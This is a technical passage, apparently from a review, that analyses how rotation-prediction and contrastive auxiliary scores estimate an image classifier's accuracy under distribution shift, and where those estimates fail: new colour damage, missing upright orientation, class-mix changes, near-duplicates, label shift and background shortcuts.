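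The three papers don't test rotation prediction on vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images with text. Repeating that training with a rotation task would take a lot of compute, so the practical option would be to add a rotation head to the frozen network. This would be much like the rotation baseline in the 2023 competition, which failed to beat average confidence.

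## Why the two error rates move together

Deng and colleagues explain the correlation by the shared backbone. The classification and auxiliary heads use the same features, and training fits those features to images like the ones in the training set. The features fit images from other sources less well, so accuracy falls on both tasks, and it falls further when the shift is larger. *CAME* gives a similar reason for the contrastive task, which is that both tasks produce features that separate the classes.

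Deng and colleagues write only that the shared backbone "might be the reason", and they report no experiment that tests this. Another possible explanation is the images themselves. Heavy noise hides the object, so any network would struggle to classify it and to predict its rotation, whether or not the two tasks share any layers. One could test this by training separate networks for classification and rotation prediction, then scoring both on the same shifted test sets. If the correlation were nearly as high as with joint training, the shared backbone would explain little of it. Neither paper reports this comparison.

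Under either explanation, the two error rates move together only if shifts damage what both tasks rely on, but a shift might damage something that only one of them relies on.

### A linear model of damage

A simple model illustrates how this affects the estimates, though real accuracy doesn't fall in a straight line as images get worse.

Suppose a shift can do several kinds of damage, such as blurring outlines or changing colours. The vector d lists how much of each kind a test set has, measured from the average of the calibration sets. Each unit of damage costs each task a fixed number of accuracy points, so the main task loses α·d points and the auxiliary task loses β·d. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the damage over the calibration sets, the correlation between the two accuracies and the slope of the calibration line are

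r = αᵀΣβ / √(αᵀΣα · βᵀΣβ),

w = αᵀΣβ / βᵀΣβ.

On a new test set, the estimate is too high by (α − wβ)·d points.

α and β are properties of the network, but Σ depends on the transformations chosen for the calibration sets, so the correlation reflects the calibration sets as much as the model.

For example, let t be damage to outlines and c damage to colours. Accuracy falls by 0.5t + c points on the main task and by 0.5t points on the auxiliary task, because identifying an object's orientation requires its outline but not its colour. Across the calibration sets, t and c are independent, with standard deviations of 20 and 2. Then αᵀΣβ and βᵀΣβ are both 0.25 × 20² = 100, and αᵀΣα is 100 + 2² = 104. This gives r = 100/√(104 × 100) = 0.98 and w = 1.

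Suppose a test set has t = 10 and c = 20, perhaps because it comes from a camera that records colours differently. Classifier accuracy is 25 points below the calibration average, but the auxiliary score is only 5 points below, so the method underestimates the loss by 20 points. The auxiliary score doesn't look unusual, because scores on the calibration sets have a standard deviation of 10 points.

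If the calibration sets had varied more in colour, with a standard deviation of 10 for c instead of 2, r would have been 0.71. With a standard deviation of 20, it would have been 0.45. The network and the slope are the same in all three cases. Adding strong colour changes to the calibration sets would therefore lower r and make the method look worse, but the lower r would be a better guide to the method's errors on new data.

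The estimate can be wrong even when the two error rates are perfectly correlated on the calibration set. Suppose every transformation in that set damages colours in proportion to outlines, with c = 0.2t. The main task then loses 0.7t and the auxiliary task 0.5t, so r is 1 and w is 1.4. On the new test set, the method gives an estimated loss of 7 points, but the actual loss is 25.

### How much can two heads share?

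The estimate is right for every possible shift only if α = wβ, meaning that each kind of damage affects the two tasks in the same proportion. A shared backbone doesn't guarantee this. In the ResNet-50 that Deng and colleagues trained on 12 classes of COCO photographs, the rotation head computes four scores from 2,048 features, and its answer depends only on the differences between those scores, three of which are independent. The class head has 12 scores and 11 independent differences. Counting dimensions, the features can therefore move in at least eight independent directions that change the class scores relative to each other but leave the rotation answer exactly the same. This count doesn't show whether real shifts move features in those directions.

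Some corruptions apparently damage a classifier in ways that rotation, confidence and agreement scores all misjudge. On the corrupted CIFAR-100 images of Yu and colleagues, the rotation-based estimates tended to err in the same direction as the estimates from the other two scores. If the scatter around the calibration line were pure noise, these errors would be unrelated.

Yu and colleagues give their own linear model of one way this can happen. It is a regression with more input variables than training examples, using the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. Any part of a new input that is orthogonal to all the training inputs then has no effect on the prediction, even though the correct answer may depend on it.

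Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ was 0 in every training example, so the model learns to predict x₁. On new inputs with x₂ = 3, its predictions look the same as before, but all of them are wrong by 3. A method that uses only the model's outputs cannot detect this. Yu and colleagues offer this limitation to explain why confidence-based error estimates on CIFAR-100 did well on test sets with error rates below 40% but were often too low on harder ones.

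An auxiliary task has an advantage here because its correct answers are available. If the auxiliary label is x₁ + γx₂, a model trained on the same inputs also learns to predict x₁, and its error on the new inputs is 3γ. The auxiliary error therefore rises unless γ is 0. In principle, a rotation score could reveal damage that leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged. On Yu and colleagues' data, its misses resembled those of average confidence, so it doesn't seem to have done this very often.

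### The bound behind contrastive scores

*CAME* supports its method with a theorem from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Chaos is a Ladder*. The theorem relates two losses. L_NCE is the contrastive loss with M negatives per copy, leaving the partner out of the denominator. L_μ is the cross-entropy loss of a class-mean classifier, which has no trained head. It averages the features of each of the K classes and scores an image by the dot product of its features with each average. For the network f* that minimises the contrastive loss,

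L_NCE(f*) − O(1/√M) ≤ L_μ(f*) + ln(M/K) ≤ L_NCE(f*) + O(1/√M).

The term ln(M/K) corrects for the different numbers of terms in the two denominators, and O(1/√M) is an error that shrinks as the number of negatives grows.

The argument is simplest when all images of a class have identical features. The features of an image's partner then equal the class average, so similarity to the partner is the same as similarity to the average. The negatives are a random sample of class averages, and with enough of them the contrastive denominator approaches M/K times the class-mean denominator. In their extended version of this theory, Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound of e/√M on the remaining error, which is 0.17 for the M = 254 negatives in a batch of 128 images.

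Wang and colleagues need several assumptions to reach this state. Altering an image must never change its class. At the minimum of the contrastive loss, the two altered copies of an image must have the same features. The images of each class must also form a connected network. Two images are linked if some alteration of one is identical to some alteration of the other, as when two cars are both cropped to the same wheel. Linked images then have the same features, and so do all images joined by a chain of links.

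Zhang and colleagues checked the links on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images, counting two images as linked if a pretrained network gave some of their altered copies nearly the same features. With SimCLR's default crops, 96.4% of the links joined images of the same class. If the links were exact, even one of the other 3.6% would force all the images in two internally connected classes to have the same features. With crops of only 1% to 3% of the image, 87.6% of the links crossed classes. Fog or heavy blur probably makes different classes look more alike and adds more links between them.

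### High contrastive accuracy and class clusters

*CAME* argues that its network satisfies the assumptions on CIFAR-10.1 because contrastive accuracy there was high (88.47%) and a two-dimensional plot of the features shows clusters by class.

High contrastive accuracy is poor evidence that images of the same class have similar features. If all trucks had identical features, the network couldn't tell one truck's copy from another's. If every class were like this, contrastive accuracy would be about 8% with ten equally common classes, batches of 128 images and ties broken at random. The table compares this case with the counterexample from *Chaos is a Ladder*, in which the two copies of each image match perfectly but different images are scattered at random, regardless of class. The numbers are calculated for a high-dimensional feature space and a temperature of 1.

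| Features | Contrastive loss − ln(M/K) | Class-mean loss | Contrastive accuracy | Class-mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point per class, spread evenly | 1.38 | 1.38 | 8% | 100% |
| Images scattered at random | 1.31 | 2.30 | 100% | about 10% |

The useless features have the lower contrastive loss and higher contrastive accuracy. Wang and colleagues accept that a low contrastive loss alone can't guarantee good classification.

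Class clusters can still be fairly tight at a contrastive accuracy of 88%, as long as the copies of each image are closer together than the images within a cluster. But that accuracy doesn't show that the spread within classes is negligible, which *CAME* requires. The plot doesn't show this either, because it uses features from the classification side of the network, which learned from labels, while the theorem is about the features in the contrastive loss.

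### Applying the bound to a shifted test set

The theorem covers only the network that minimises the contrastive loss on the distribution in question. The network in *CAME* minimised a different loss on the training data, in which the contrastive part had a weight of 0.001. *CAME* nevertheless assumes that the bound holds "in any unseen test data distribution".

Wang and colleagues do have a bound for arbitrary networks, which *CAME* discusses in an appendix. It assumes only that alterations preserve the class, so it can apply to shifted data. But it contains the variance V of the features within each class:

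L_NCE − √V − V/2 − O(1/√M) ≤ L_μ + ln(M/K) ≤ L_NCE + √V + O(1/√M).

Computing V requires class labels, which the test set lacks. The bound is also very loose. If two images of the same class have an average cosine similarity of 0.75, then V is 0.25, and the upper and lower limits are 1.125 apart even with unlimited negatives. That gap is larger than the whole difference in class-mean loss between perfect and useless features, which is 0.93 in the table.

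Zhang and colleagues replace V with quantities that don't require perfect matching. If the two copies of an image have features at most ε apart, and D is the largest radius of any class's network of links, the upper limit rises by 2Dε. It rises by another 4√q if a pair of copies has different classes with probability q. For D = 2, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.01, each term adds 0.4, and their sum of 0.8 again nearly uses up the 0.93.

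A low temperature makes this worse. The theorem has no temperature term, which is equivalent to setting τ = 1. *CAME* trained with τ = 0.07, so every similarity in its contrastive loss is about 14 times as large. Giving the class-mean classifier the same temperature would also multiply the √V term by about 14, but a ten-class classifier that assigns equal probability to every class would still have a loss of 2.30.

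The bound also applies to a different classifier from the one deployed. The class averages in L_μ come from the same distribution as the test images, so they shift with the images, while the deployed head has fixed weights. Suppose a new camera turns all feature vectors by the same angle, so that trucks and dogs swap positions. The contrastive loss stays the same because it depends only on the angles between feature vectors. The class-mean classifier also does as well as before, because its averages have moved too. But a head trained on the old positions would classify every truck as a dog. A rotation score is less exposed to this problem because the rotation head also has fixed weights, so its predictions would probably change.

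In *CAME*, the projection head and the class head also take the backbone's output as input separately. Even if the bound were tight, it would apply to a classifier built on the projection head's output rather than to the classifier being evaluated.

Finally, the theorem bounds a loss, while the method estimates accuracy. With two classes, a classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.51 on every image has a loss of 0.67 and an accuracy of 100%. At 0.49, the loss is 0.71 and the accuracy is 0%. The error rate still can't exceed the average loss divided by ln 2 (0.69), because the true class of a misclassified image gets a probability of at most ½, which means a loss of at least ln 2. But even the lowest class-mean loss in the table, 1.38, gives a limit of about 200%, so it doesn't constrain the error rate. *CAME* also replaces the contrastive loss with contrastive accuracy, and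 the table shows how differently those two can behave.

The correlations *CAME* measured don't depend on the theorem, but without it there is one less reason to expect the same relationship under untested kinds of shift. The shared-feature conjecture is still the better explanation, and it has some experimental support.

### When a step on one loss lowers the other

That support comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained networks jointly on classification and rotation prediction, as Deng and colleagues did a year later, but kept training them during testing. Before classifying a test image, their method rotates it and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss to adjust the shared layers. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes for the next image.

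On CIFAR-10-C, the ten-step version always had a lower classification error than the same jointly trained network without the extra steps. On CIFAR-10.1, the error fell from 16.7% to 15.9%, a difference of only about 16 images out of 2,000. These steps used no class labels, so the classifier improved because the shared features became better for predicting rotation. This is stronger evidence for shared features than a correlation across test sets, because it comes from changing the features and observing both tasks.

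Sun and colleagues explain the effect with a small linear model. A shared matrix A turns an input x into features Ax. The main head predicts v·Ax and the auxiliary head predicts w·Ax, where w is now a vector of head weights. Both tasks have a squared-error loss. If e_m and e_s are the true values minus the predictions of the main and auxiliary heads, the gradients of the two losses with respect to A have the inner product

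e_m e_s (v·w) ‖x‖².

This is positive if both heads err in the same direction and v·w is positive. A small enough step that lowers the auxiliary loss then also lowers the main loss.

Their theorem extends this to other losses. It assumes that the main loss is convex and smooth in the network's parameters, with curvature of at most S, and that neither gradient is ever longer than G. If the inner product of the gradients on a test image exceeds some ε > 0, one step of size η = ε/(SG²) on the auxiliary loss lowers the main loss on that image. The reason is that the main loss changes by less than

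−ηε + ½Sη²G² = −ε²/(2SG²),

which is negative. Deep networks aren't convex, though this short argument uses only the smoothness and the limit on the gradients.

To test whether the condition matters in a real network, Sun and colleagues computed the average gradient inner product on each of the 75 test sets of CIFAR-10-C and compared it with the improvement in classification error. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version. Some of this correlation may be due to the severity of the corruption. An inner product grows with the length of the gradients and with their agreement in direction, and badly corrupted images tend to produce long gradients and leave more room for improvement. The cosine of the angle between the gradients would have separated direction from length.

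The theorem is of limited use for accuracy estimation because it covers changes to the network on a fixed image, whereas an estimator has the harder task of handling changes in the images with a fixed network. In the colour example, the two tasks' sensitivities to damage were α = (0.5, 1) and β = (0.5, 0). If these were the weights of the two heads, v·w would be 0.25. Because this is positive, a small step on the auxiliary loss would help the classifier whenever both heads erred in the same direction. Yet the accuracy estimate was off by 20 points. Test-time training requires the angle between the two heads' weights to be below 90 degrees, and here it is 63, but accurate estimates under every kind of damage would require an angle of zero.

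The inner product also cannot be used to check a new test set, because computing the gradient of the main loss requires the missing class labels. It can be measured on the calibration sets, but a test set with unusual colour damage might differ from all of them.

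## When the auxiliary task fails and the classifier does not

Sometimes a shift lowers the auxiliary score but not the classifier's accuracy. The accuracy estimate then falls, which is a false alarm. In the linear model, this is damage that lowers only the auxiliary score. A hospital that trusted the estimate might stop using a good classifier.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail on images such as those of balls and aeroplanes, where even a person may be unable to tell how far the image has been rotated. They also adopt a condition from Sun and colleagues, who require the auxiliary task to be "both well defined and non-trivial". It must be possible to work out the right answer from the image, but not through a cue unrelated to its content.

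Sun and colleagues arrived at this condition when test-time training failed to help with aeroplanes in video frames. Accuracy on aeroplanes stayed at 70.2% after the extra training steps, while accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%. When they looked at some of the aeroplane frames, they found planes in open sky, which often have no recognisable upright position. Most frames also had black margins on two sides, which reveal part of the answer. This is weak evidence for the condition, because accuracy on cars didn't improve either, although a car has an obvious right way up. The ship percentages also equal 6/9 and 7/9, so that gain could come from a single image.

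Easy cues can cause false alarms too. Margins on the left and right show whether an image is on its side, but not whether it is upside down, so a network that relied only on them would predict rotation with 50% accuracy. If the training images had such margins and the new ones didn't, this accuracy could fall even if the objects were just as clear. *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Computer Vision Tasks* (2019) warns that training on full images may lead to a trivial solution, and crops the images before rotating them.

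### Images without an upright position

People usually take photographs with the camera upright, so rotation prediction is well defined except for round objects, according to *Experimenting with Self-Supervision using Rotation Prediction for Image Captioning* (2021). Microscope images of tissue, by contrast, look plausible at any angle because they show many cells scattered in arbitrary places, as Kang, Song and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Learning on Diverse Pathology Datasets*. *Unsupervised Representation Learning from Pathology Images with Multi-directional Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2021) adds that a whole slide can have a meaningful orientation, but small patches of lymph node don't. The tumour detector in the hospital example classifies such patches.

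If the training images have no upright position, the rotation score should stay near 25% on every test set. The method is then useless, but the developer can see this before anyone uses the classifier, so it doesn't cause a false alarm. A false alarm requires training images with an upright position and test images without one. For example, a network might learn to identify apple varieties from photographs of apples on the tree, then sort loose apples on a conveyor belt. The branch that showed which way was up is gone, but the colour and pattern of the skin still show the variety.

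A network may also use a cue that has little to do with the objects. *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) lists lighting and shadows among the cues that reveal an image's orientation. It describes rotation prediction as particularly valuable for radiographs and CT and MRI scans, which show whole anatomical structures. In images of cells, uneven lighting might be the only cue available, and a new microscope could remove it without making the cells harder to classify.

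Overhead images are a less clear case. The review *Self-supervised Learning in Remote Sensing* (2022) describes two studies that used rotation prediction in classifying overhead scenes, one of which trained the two tasks jointly. Shadows could make it possible to predict rotation in these images. Satellite images usually have north at the top, and midday shadows point north in Europe but south in Australia. A rotation head that learned to rely on shadows in European images could get most Australian images wrong, while the classifier recognised harbours and car parks as well as before.

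On tissue images, improving the classifier may even make rotation prediction worse. *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?* (Elphick, Turajlic and Yang, 2024) compared twelve networks pretrained on tissue patches. Those trained on randomly rotated patches produced features that changed much less when a patch was rotated. If the features didn't change at all, a rotation head would give the same answer for all four copies of an image and score exactly 25%. *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) tested networks that process an image at several orientations at once. Going from one orientation to eight raised tumour classification accuracy from 86.3% to 89.2%, and the predictions varied less when the researchers rotated the input. A hospital would want a classifier to be insensitive to rotation, but that insensitivity removes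 the information the rotation head needs.

Switching to jigsaw puzzles probably wouldn't help. In *Self-Path*, Koohbanani, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2020) doubt that jigsaws are useful on tissue because cells, unlike the parts of a dog, don't have consistent positions. They propose training the network to predict the magnification instead (5, 10, 20 or 40 times), which it can infer from the size of the nuclei. But they note that the resolution at a given magnification varies between scanners, so a new scanner could cause a false alarm here too. They designed the task to improve classifiers, and it seems nobody has published a test of it as a proxy for accuracy.

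The simplest check for a missing upright position is the rotation score on held-out images from the training source. If it is near 25%, the network hasn't learned the task, and fitting a calibration line is pointless. If it is high there but low on the new images, the evaluator can compare scores across predicted classes. A low score only among images the classifier labels as balls suggests that the score is low because balls have no upright position. This isn't conclusive, because that group may include misclassified images, such as a truck so blurred that the classifier labels it a ball.

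### Cell images in RxRx1

RxRx1 contains cell images from many experimental batches. Xie and colleagues tested their three networks on images from outside the training data. The last column below gives the chance that three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have an R² at least as high as rotation's.

| Network | R² for rotation | ρ for rotation | R² for average confidence | Chance of rotation's R² or higher |
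|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.821 | 1.000 | 0.951 | 28% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.740 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 34% |
| WRN-50-2 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.941 | 89% |

The reason for assuming three pairs is that every rank correlation reported for RxRx1, across 12 estimators and three networks, is either 1.000 or 0.500. With three test sets and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and Xie and colleagues report absolute values. For three points, the chance that R² reaches x or more is

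P(R² ≥ x) = 1 − (2/π) arcsin √x.

Three test sets can't show that the 0.031 reflects cells having no upright position. An R² of 0.821 would come up by chance more than a quarter of the time, and a perfect rank correlation (in either direction) a third of the time. The three networks also seem to share these test sets, so they aren't three independent experiments. The results for confidence look much better, but unrelated numbers would match each of them 14% to 19% of the time.

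The rotation scores would be more informative than R². If the networks scored about 25% on held-out images from the training batches, the images contained no cue to the angle that the networks could learn. If they scored 90%, some cue revealed the angle, and the question would be whether other batches contain it.

### Turned cameras

Suppose someone mounts a camera sideways, so every image is already turned by 90 degrees. The scoring program turns each image by a further r degrees and counts r as the correct answer. A perfect rotation head predicts r + 90 every time, so it scores 0%. The line through the chance levels and the clean CIFAR-10 results of Deng and colleagues converts a score of 0% to an estimated accuracy of −22%.

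A few sideways images are more dangerous than a failure that produces an impossible estimate, because the estimate stays plausible. Phones often store a photograph sideways with a tag recording which way is up, and some software ignores the tag. If this happened to 10% of otherwise clean images, the rotation score would fall from 91.3% to about 82.4%, and the estimated classifier accuracy would fall from 94.8% to about 83%.

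The pattern of rotation errors helps to identify this problem. For each copy of an image, subtract the angle that the program applied from the angle that the head predicted, and call the result the offset (counting −90 as 270). A right answer has an offset of 0. With a good rotation head, one would expect these patterns:

| Test images | Four offsets for one image | Offsets across images | Score |
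|---|---|---|---|
| Upright and clear | All 0° | The same | Near 100% |
| All turned by 90° | All 90° | The same | Near 0% |
| Each turned by a random multiple of 90° | Equal | Vary | Near 25% |
| No upright position | Differ | Vary | Near 25% |
| Damaged beyond recognition | Differ | Vary | Near 25% |

If most offsets are 90 degrees, the evaluator can rotate the whole test set back and score it again. The offsets can't distinguish the last two rows, where an image either has no upright position or is too damaged for the network to find it. They can also mislead when an object has a direction but no fixed orientation. For example, the rotation head may treat the nose of an aircraft seen from below as the top. The four offsets then agree for each aircraft but vary between aircraft, as they would for randomly rotated photographs.

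Turning the images back doesn't show that the classifier was accurate on them as they arrived. Its class head was trained only on upright images, so the auxiliary task's failure may partly reflect a real loss of accuracy. Another check that needs no labels is to classify each image in both orientations and count how often the predicted class changes. If it changes for 3% of the images, accuracy in the two orientations differs by at most 3 percentage points, since an unchanged prediction is either right both times or wrong both times. If it changes for 40%, accuracy could differ by as much as 40 points or hardly at all, and labels are needed to measure the difference.

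Camera rotation affects contrastive accuracy less. Both augmented copies of an image are rotated the same way, so each copy is still most similar to the other unless the network's features become much worse on sideways images.

### Changes in the mix of classes

Suppose rotation accuracy is 95% on most classes and 40% on ball-like ones. If ball-like objects make up 10% of the test set, overall rotation accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%. If they make up 50%, it is 67.5%, even though rotation accuracy on each class is unchanged. With a slope of 1.28, the estimate of classifier accuracy falls by 28 points, but the classifier's real accuracy doesn't change if it is equally accurate on both groups.

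More generally, let πₖ be the share of class k in the test set, sₖ the rotation accuracy on that class and aₖ the classification accuracy. If only the shares change, by Δπₖ, then

change in estimate = w Σₖ Δπₖ sₖ,

change in accuracy = Σₖ Δπₖ aₖ,

where w is the slope of the calibration line. The two changes agree for every possible mix only if aₖ − wsₖ is the same for all classes. There is no reason to expect this, since balls can be easy to name and impossible to orient.

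The usual calibration sets can't reveal the problem, because they all come from one seed set and keep its class proportions. If 10% of the seed images show balls, adding blur or noise can't produce a set in which half do. *CAME* acknowledges as a limitation its assumption that transformed images resemble the unknown data. Calibration sets with different mixes would be easy to add by drawing more images from some classes than from others. If the points from these sets lie far from the line, the score is sensitive to the mix.

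For a new test set, the evaluator can compute the rotation score separately for each predicted class. If the class scores are still 95% and 40% and only the group sizes have changed, the new class mix is the likely cause of the change in the overall score. Weighting the class scores by the old class shares then brings the overall score back to 89.5%.

But the same numbers could come from a failing classifier. Suppose 10% of the images still show balls, but fog makes the classifier mistake trucks for balls in another 40%. If the fog also reduces rotation accuracy on those trucks to 40%, the scores and group sizes are the same as in the harmless case. Correcting for the mix would then hide a loss of about 40 points in classifier accuracy. Someone could tell the two cases apart by looking at 20 of the images classified as balls, which amounts to labelling a small sample.

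### Near-duplicate images

Near-duplicates can lower contrastive accuracy a lot. If each image has one indistinguishable twin in its batch, two candidates match equally well, and the network picks the right one only half the time. On the CIFAR-10 line in *CAME*, halving a contrastive accuracy of 88.5% lowers the estimated classifier accuracy from 80% to 48%. The classifier and the rotation head process each image separately, so the twins don't affect their accuracy. If the network has both auxiliary heads, a large gap between the contrastive and rotation scores is therefore a useful warning.

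Shuffling helps if duplicates are rare. In a shuffled set of 10,000 images where each has one duplicate, an image and its duplicate have only a 1.3% chance of landing in the same batch of 128. Shuffling doesn't help much with video, however. If 1,000 frames come from ten clips of 100 nearly identical frames each, a batch of 128 contains on average about 13 frames from each clip, and contrastive accuracy falls to about 8%. Overlapping satellite tiles or neighbouring patches from one tissue slide could cause a milder form of this problem.

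To check for duplicates, the evaluator can look at the network's wrong picks. If most of them look nearly identical to the right answer, duplicates are lowering the score. Keeping one image from each group of near-duplicates and scoring again with the same batch size should then raise it. Sun and colleagues used a video benchmark of 1,109 short clips and reported results on only one frame from each.

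The search for duplicates shouldn't use the network's own features. If fog makes the network give different trucks the same features, they will look like duplicates, and removing them would hide a real failure. Comparing pixels avoids relying on those features, although heavy fog makes the pixels more alike too. Removing duplicates also makes the estimate refer to accuracy per clip rather than per frame. A classifier that gets one long clip wrong and nine short ones right is right on 90% of the clips but may be wrong on most of the frames.

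## When the classifier fails and the auxiliary task does not

A shift can also lower the classifier's accuracy while the auxiliary score stays high. This is more dangerous than a false alarm, which gives someone a reason to look at the images, because the hospital keeps using a classifier it wrongly believes is accurate.

### Same images, different labels

An auxiliary score depends only on the network and the images. Suppose two test sets contain the same images but have different correct labels. Both get the same score, so the calibration line gives both the same accuracy estimate. If the classifier is right on 90% of the images in one set and 60% in the other, the best compromise is 75%, which is off by 15 points for each set. The same limit applies to average confidence, feature distance and every other estimator that doesn't use the new labels.

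*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), which proposed average thresholded confidence, states this limit precisely. Its first proposition assumes that we know the training distribution P(x, y) and the distribution of new inputs Q(x) exactly. Without further assumptions, accuracy on the new data is identifiable if and only if P(x, y) and Q(x) uniquely determine Q(y|x), the label probabilities for each new input. Collecting more unlabelled images doesn't remove this limit, because the proposition already assumes perfect knowledge of Q(x).

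One direction of the proof is immediate, since anyone who knows Q(y|x) can calculate the error of any classifier. For the other direction, take two classes and two candidates for the label probabilities, Q₁ and Q₂, that both fit everything we know. Then choose a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever Q₁ gives class 1 a higher probability than Q₂ does, and class 1 wherever Q₁ gives it a lower one. Its error rate under Q₁ exceeds its error rate under Q₂ by

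∫ |Q₁(1|x) − Q₂(1|x)| Q(x) dx,

which is positive if the candidates differ on any inputs that actually occur. The unlabelled images look the same in both cases, so no estimator can tell which error rate is the real one. As a corollary, no single method works for every kind of shift.

This proof works only if we can choose the classifier. The accuracy of a given classifier is the probability that its predicted class is correct, averaged over the new inputs, so we need only this average and not the label probabilities of every image. This makes accuracy estimation more feasible than the proposition might suggest, but the average still depends on the labels.

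Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem with two common assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the label probabilities for a given image stay the same. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the mix of images within each class stays the same. In an example with invented numbers, a classifier calls every dark skin spot malignant and every light one benign. Half the spots in the training data are malignant. Of these, 90% look dark, compared with 30% of the benign spots, so the classifier is 80% accurate. At a new clinic, 84% of the spots look dark.

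Suppose a classifier labels dark skin spots malignant and light ones benign. In training, 90% of malignant spots were dark and 70% of benign spots were light. In the new data, 84% of spots are dark. If this is label shift, 90% of the new spots must be malignant, and accuracy is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 88%. If it is covariate shift, a dark spot is still malignant 75% of the time and a light one still benign 87.5% of the time, as in training, so accuracy is 0.84 × 75 + 0.16 × 87.5 = 77%. The photographs are the same in both cases, so any auxiliary score computed from them is the same too.

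Garg and colleagues claim that, in their example, the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier. Their derivation has a sign error, and the claim is false. If the two classes are equally common in training, a classifier that divides them at the midpoint has the same error rate under both assumptions. The mistake doesn't affect the proposition, which needs only one classifier whose error rates differ.

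### Changed definitions and unseen classes

The simplest failure that the auxiliary task can't detect is a change in what a label means. Suppose the training hospitals didn't count isolated tumour cells as tumour, but a new hospital does. If isolated cells are the only tumour in 8% of its patches, and the classifier labels all of these patches as normal, accuracy is 8 points lower than under the old definition. The auxiliary score is the same under both definitions because it is computed from the images alone, and this would be true of any other self-supervised task.

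Classes that never appeared in training are a less extreme case, because the images do change. If a fraction u of the test images belongs to such classes, and the classifier's accuracy on the rest is a, its overall accuracy is (1 − u)a. The auxiliary score falls only if the auxiliary task is harder on the new objects. A network trained without any pictures of bicycles may still be able to use the sky and the road to predict which way up a photograph of a bicycle is.

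The CIFAR-10 network of Deng and colleagues has 91.3% rotation accuracy and 94.8% classification accuracy on clean images. If 20% of new images showed bicycles, which are not a CIFAR-10 class, classification accuracy would fall to 75.8%. If rotation accuracy were the same on bicycles as on other images, the estimate of classification accuracy would stay at 94.8%. Even if rotation accuracy on bicycles were only 80%, overall rotation accuracy would fall by just 2.3 points. The line through the chance levels and the clean results has a slope of 1.28, so the estimate would fall to 91.9%, which is still 16 points too high.

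New subtypes of familiar classes could cause the same problem, since a Dalmatian has an upright position just as a poodle does. Garg and colleagues tested confidence-based estimators on both familiar and unseen subtypes of the BREEDS classes, but the later rotation experiments on these benchmarks apparently did not cover both. The table gives the confidence-based estimators' mean absolute error in percentage points, after Garg and colleagues adjusted the classifier's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data from the training source.

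| Benchmark | Subtypes | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | Familiar | 10.9 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| Entity-13 | Unseen | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | Familiar | 14.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |
| Entity-30 | Unseen | 26.3 | 23.2 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | Familiar | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17 | Unseen | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | Familiar | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
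| Nonliving-26 | Unseen | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The errors are larger on unseen subtypes in every case, often about twice as large. Garg and colleagues fitted a calibration line for the difference of confidences on familiar Living-17 subtypes, then applied it to the unseen subtypes. This reduced the error from 24.4 points to 13.3, still more than the 10.2 points of average thresholded confidence without a line. The plotted results for familiar and unseen subtypes lay along clearly different lines, and they found a similar gap for all the other methods they tested.

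Rotation wasn't among those methods, because Garg and colleagues left out estimators that change how the classifier trains. A rotation line fitted to corrupted images of familiar subtypes may well have the same weakness. Holding back some subtypes of each class from training and adding them to the calibration sets could test this.

### Misleading backgrounds and shortcut cues

A classifier may use the background to identify an object. If nearly all the cows in its training set stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, it can tell them apart by the ground. It will then misclassify many cows on a beach, but a rotation head can still predict the image's rotation from the animal's legs and the horizon.

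Suppose the classifier is always right when the background fits the object and right 40% of the time when it doesn't. If 10% of the training images and half of the new images have mismatched backgrounds, its error rate rises from 6% to 30%. The rotation score stays the same if images with matched and mismatched backgrounds are equally easy to orient.

The classifier's confidence can be a better proxy in this case. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier that relies on one reliable feature and one misleading one, average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy correctly when only the share of mismatched cases changes. In the example, the method would pick the confidence cut-off that 6% of the training images fall below. All of these have mismatched backgrounds, because the classifier is less confident when the two features disagree. When mismatched images become five times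 as common, five times as many images fall below the cut-off, which gives the correct error rate of 30%. The guarantee no longer holds if the images within each group change too. For example, the method can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature becomes weaker.

Calibration sets with randomly replaced backgrounds might expose a classifier's reliance on the background. Many of their images would pair an object with a background that doesn't match it, so the classifier would be less accurate on these sets than on others with the same rotation score. Blur and noise can't expose this reliance because they leave each object on its original background.

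The auxiliary task can have shortcuts of its own. Noroozi and Favaro's jigsaw networks matched the edges of tiles when there were no gaps between them. For rotation, a printed letter in the corner of a radiograph could reveal the angle even if the rest of the image were unreadable. If a new group of patients were harder to diagnose, classifier accuracy might then fall while rotation accuracy stayed high, because the letter would be as clear as before.

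A high correlation on the calibration sets doesn't rule out such a shortcut. Blur damages both the letter and the anatomy, so the two accuracies could fall together. A more direct test is to cover the middle of each image with grey and recompute the rotation score. If it stays far above 25%, the network can find the angle without the object. Covering the borders instead shows how well the network does without the corner marks, though an unfamiliar grey frame could also lower the score.

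### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image with small changes calculated to make a classifier fail. Yu and colleagues used such images to stress-test accuracy estimators. They adjusted the pixels of the CIFAR-10 test images in 20 steps, each designed to mislead the classifier, while keeping the change to every pixel within a limit ε. They tried limits from 0.25 to 8, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

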